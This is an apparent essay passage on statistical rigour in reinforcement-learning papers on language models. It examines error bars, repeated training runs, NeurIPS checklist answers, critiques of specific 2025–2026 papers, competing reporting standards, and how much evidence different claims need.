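Few readers can rerun a training experiment, so they depend on what the paper reports. Nobody seems to have systematically counted how many reinforcement learning papers on language models report error bars, repeat their training or test for significance. Chandrahas calls reporting a single score without a significance test the dominant practice in language-model evaluation, but gives no figure. Chandrahas also reports that Dror and colleagues found in 2018 that papers in computational linguistics routinely ignored or misapplied significance tests, and that Card and colleagues found in 2020 that many standard test sets were too small to reliably detect the effects that papers claimed. Both studies predate RLVR. The examples below therefore show what some researchers do, but can't establish how common those practices are.

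### Test settings behind 21 published scores

Hochlehnert and colleagues came closest to a survey by listing how developers tested 21 open models on AIME 2024. Ten of the models were trained with reinforcement learning and 11 with supervised fine-tuning.

| Setting | What the developers used |
|---|---|
| Answers per question | 1 (3 models), 4 or 5 (5), 16 or 32 (5), 64 (7), not listed (1) |
| Temperature | 0 (5 models), 0.4 (1), 0.6 (11), 0.7 (3), not listed (1) |
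| Evaluation program | Seven named programs (13 models), a custom one (4), not listed (4) |

Evaluation settings are more uniform than the ranges suggest. Eleven models share the same temperature, top-p and token cap, including all seven trained with reinforcement learning starting from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. But among those seven, one score averages 5 answers per question and another averages 64. If run-to-run variation matched what Hochlehnert and colleagues measured for the starting model, the first score would have a standard error of about 2.1 points and the second about 0.6.

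Two models are listed with a temperature of 0 and 64 answers per question. At that temperature, a model gives the same answer every time, apart from rounding effects, so either the entry is wrong or the 64 answers carry little more information than one.

Of the 20 models with a listed number of answers per question, 12 meet the recommended minimum of ten. The list doesn't include the number of training runs for each model, so readers can't tell from it whether any of these gains would recur in a second run.

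### How researchers answer the checklist

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has a checklist for authors. One question is whether the paper reports suitable error bars or other information about statistical significance. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable, and add a short justification.

The guidance sensibly tells authors to answer yes only if error bars, intervals or tests accompany at least the results behind the main claims. Authors should also state what kind of variation the error bars cover, and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. The examples of variation include repeating the whole run and varying the split between training and test data, so a team that trains once and tests the result ten times can answer yes. The guidance warns authors that reviewers will view a "no" to the question about reproducibility unfavorably, but gives no such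 warning about statistical significance.

In *LoopRPT*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used competition mathematics to train models that pass each token through the same layers several times, and they reported gains on other tests too. They say they averaged all results over three random seeds but report no error bars or statistical tests. Adding error bars would have required no further training runs, because they already had the separate results they used to calculate the averages.

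Readers can work out some of the missing information. The smaller model gained 0.27 points on MMLU, less than one standard error by the rule of thumb for a single answer per question. The larger one gained 3.6 points on GSM8K, about 3.5 standard errors. But readers cannot tell whether the three seeds gave similar gains, or whether the seeds were used for training or only for testing. The study does take care to include two control methods with the same data and number of training steps.

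*ML-AutoResearch* (Cai, Saeidi and Behl, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen models on recordings of GPT-5 doing machine-learning research tasks, which is imitation rather than reinforcement learning. The team also answered no on the checklist, saying repeated training was "not feasible under our compute budget", but the appendix reports three training runs at each of two model sizes. A caption there mentions "rebuttal results", so the team may have done the extra runs after reviewers asked for them and forgotten to update the checklist.

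The repeated runs changed the result considerably. The table shows gains in the paper's main score, which is close to 1 for these models.

| Model size | Gain of the main model | Average gain over three training runs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.081 (9.1%) | 0.039 (4.4%) |
| 14 billion | 0.055 (5.9%) | 0.036 (4.0%) |

If the paper's ± values are standard deviations between runs, each average gain is only about one and a half standard errors. The method probably helps, because the main models also improved at a third size and on a second benchmark. The abstract reports a gain of "up to 9%", but half of that is a better estimate for the 8-billion-parameter model.

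Readers can learn even less from a yes. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025) answered yes in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models with Intrinsic Exploration*, giving as their reason that they show average performance over "multiple runs". Their results tables have no error bars, and the only averaging they describe is over 16 answers per question. Their method selects training questions partly by how predictable the wording is to the model, and they claim it needs far fewer sampled answers without losing accuracy. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it averaged 39.59% across four tests, compared with 39.45% for random selection.

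A claim of equal performance needs an interval as much as a claim of improvement does. If the interval for that 0.14-point difference ran from −3 to +3, the method might well have reduced accuracy. The method did beat random selection on all five starting models. If the two were equally good, one would beat the other on all five about 6% of the time.

Jang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Beyond What You Sample*, did more than the other three teams, but readers could still misjudge the result from the main table. They trained models in pairs, so that when all of one model's answers to a question fail, it can learn from the other's. The ± values in the main table are standard deviations across five tests of each trained model. The paper separately reports that the method also beat GRPO on average over three independent training runs.

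The smallest gain in the main table is 0.66 points, about 2.5 standard errors if we count only variation between tests. Suppose the average score also varies by 0.3 points from one training run to the next, as some averages did in *DyJR*. The smallest gain would then be only 1.3 standard errors, while the largest, 4.46 points, would still be nearly eight. The error bars in the main table are correct for what they measure, but the results from repeated training should appear beside them.

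### What the proposed standards leave out

Several groups have proposed what papers should report. Hochlehnert and colleagues make six recommendations for testing. Tu and colleagues offer a "minimum standard" for RLVR, and say that gains in reasoning should count as provisional unless they meet it. Chandak and colleagues ask for the trained model's parameters and its answers to each test question.

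| What a reader needs | Hochlehnert and colleagues | Tu and colleagues | Chandak and colleagues | NeurIPS checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated testing | At least 10 runs on small tests | At least 3 seeds | – | One way to get error bars |
| Fair test settings | Best settings for each model | Same settings and number of attempts | – | Report the settings |
| Raw answers | Yes | – | Yes | – |
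| Trained model | – | – | Yes | One option among several |
| Check for leaked questions | – | Yes | – | – |
| Check of LLM judges | – | Yes | – | – |
| Repeated training | – | Unclear | – | Optional |
| Placebo training | – | – | – | – |

Two of these standards conflict on settings. Hochlehnert and colleagues want testers to tune the temperature for each model, while Tu and colleagues want both models tested with the same settings. A team can meet both standards by reporting one comparison with tuned temperatures and another with the same settings, which is worth doing anyway if training changes which settings work best.

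Tu and colleagues propose the broadest standard. They ask for accuracy at different numbers of attempts, the share of questions each model left unanswered, accuracy on the questions both models attempted, and a measure of whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. These would reveal a model that gains only by guessing more. Earlier in the paper, they say the standard also requires either a reward for following instructions or a separate test of it. The standard itself doesn't list that requirement, though such a test would help show whether training on mathematics had damaged other abilities.

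None of the standards clearly requires repeated training. Tu and colleagues mention "three seeds" in a passage about sampling answers, so they probably mean repeated tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues cite earlier research on how much reinforcement learning varies with the seed, but ask only for more test runs. Both groups mostly retested models that other people had released, and someone with only one finished model can't measure how different a second training run would have been. Their standards suit retesting well but are incomplete for a team that trains its own models and wants to recommend the method.

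The lack of a placebo control matters just as much for claims about transfer. A team that followed every recommendation in the table and repeated its training ten times still wouldn't know whether random rewards would have produced the same gain.

### The objection that repetition costs too much

The best argument against requiring repeated training is that it uses compute that could have tested new ideas. Hochlehnert and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Jordan and colleagues as suggesting that reliably benchmarking reinforcement learning is computationally infeasible. A strict rule would also favour rich laboratories, since a university group may be able to afford only one large run.

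A simple calculation shows that the objection is partly right. Suppose a team can do 12 training runs. The true effects of its ideas average zero, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and scores also vary by 1 point from run to run. The team picks the idea that scores best.

| Plan | True gain of the chosen idea | Gain the team would report |
|---|---|---|
| Try 12 ideas once each | 1.15 | 2.30 |
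| Try 4 ideas three times each | 0.89 | 1.19 |
| Try 9 ideas once, then run the best one three more times | 1.05 | 1.05 |

These are averages over many such teams, and they assume that the older method's score is already known precisely. Trying every idea once finds the best idea, so requiring researchers to repeat every experiment would slow them down. But trying each idea only once also makes the reported gain twice as large as the true one. The third plan gives up only a tenth of a point and removes the exaggeration, as long as the team reports the three new runs and leaves out the run that led it to choose the idea. The estimate from three runs is still rough, but it is no longer biased upwards.

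So researchers can explore with single runs and repeat only what they intend to publish. If even two runs of a method are too expensive, there are several cheaper options.

One option is to repeat the experiment on a smaller model. Jang and colleagues used 40.9 GPU-hours in total to reach the models they report for one pair. Ten repeats to that point would take about 410 GPU-hours, less than the 640 that *DyJR* used for a single run. But results can change with model size, as Xi and colleagues' shopping scores did. Small repeats can show that a method works reliably at that size and give a rough idea of how much scores vary, but the large run remains a single observation.

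A team could also pair runs by seed. If the paired scores had a correlation of 0.5, the team would need half as many runs, but in reinforcement learning the correlation may be close to zero because the runs soon diverge. Pairing takes no additional compute, but a team shouldn't count on it to replace extra runs.

Publishing the raw answers takes little work and is useful whatever else the team does. Chandrahas's free program, *evalci*, takes a table of question-level scores and returns a paired confidence interval for the difference between two models. It can also group repeated answers to the same question. Chandrahas's reanalysis of published MMLU scores had to use a less sensitive unpaired test because question-level results weren't public.

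Raw answers also help readers catch mistakes. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Sun and colleagues report scores for their method and for random selection that are identical to two decimal places on three of four tests. Some of their AIME scores, such as 20.00% and 66.67%, also correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 30, which an average of 16 answers would seldom produce. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a copying error or a different way of scoring, and anyone with the raw answers could settle the question in minutes.

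Even ten thousand answers from one trained model can't show what a second training run would produce. A team that can't repeat its training at any model size should make a weaker claim.

### How much evidence each claim needs

A single training run is enough evidence for some claims, but others need much more. Each claim in the table below needs the evidence in its own row and in every row above it.

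| Claim | Additional evidence |
|---|---|
| This trained model scores higher on this benchmark | Suitable settings and equal attempts for both models, and an interval for the difference |
| This trained model is better at this kind of task | New or carefully screened questions, a second benchmark and a check of the grader |
| This method produces better models | Several training runs of each method, with a rule for choosing checkpoints that the team set in advance |
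| Narrow training with this method improves other kinds of task | Target tasks named in advance, placebo training and a control benchmark |
| This method improves general capability | Many unrelated tasks with every loss reported, several model families and sizes, and gains that better prompts or more attempts can't match |

The first two claims are about a particular model, and they are often all that a user needs. Someone choosing between two models to download doesn't need to know whether the developer could make the better one again. For example, DeepScaleR's gains on several mathematics tests held up when other teams tested it, so it is probably better at mathematics than the model it started from. Those tests can't show how reliably its training recipe works.

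The third claim is about a method, and here repeated training becomes essential. Jang and colleagues have reasonable evidence for it because they trained more than once and used three pairs of models. They also acknowledge that they studied only mathematics and only models of at most 3 billion parameters. Cai and colleagues have weaker evidence for a broader claim. Their abstract refers to "robust out-of-domain generalization", but all three of their benchmarks involve machine-learning research or closely related programming tasks, and they report repeated training for only one of them.

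Researchers sometimes make a claim higher in the table than their evidence supports, without noticing. Sun and colleagues hid the last 40% of each training question and found that the trained model could rarely solve what was left. They concluded that their gains come from better reasoning and generalization instead of memorization. The test is a fair check on whether the model had memorized its training questions, but it doesn't rule out gains from leaked test questions, formatting, or ability the model already had. The paper also lists MATH-500 as both training data and a test. That may be loose wording for the larger MATH collection, but readers need to know which dataset was used for training.

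A modest claim can still be useful. Suppose a paper reports, "One training run on logic puzzles produced a model that scored 4 points higher on these 500 mathematics problems, with a 95% interval of 1 to 7." Other researchers then know that the method may be worth trying and what they would have to repeat. "Logic puzzles improve mathematical reasoning" contains less information if it rests on the same single run, even though it sounds stronger.
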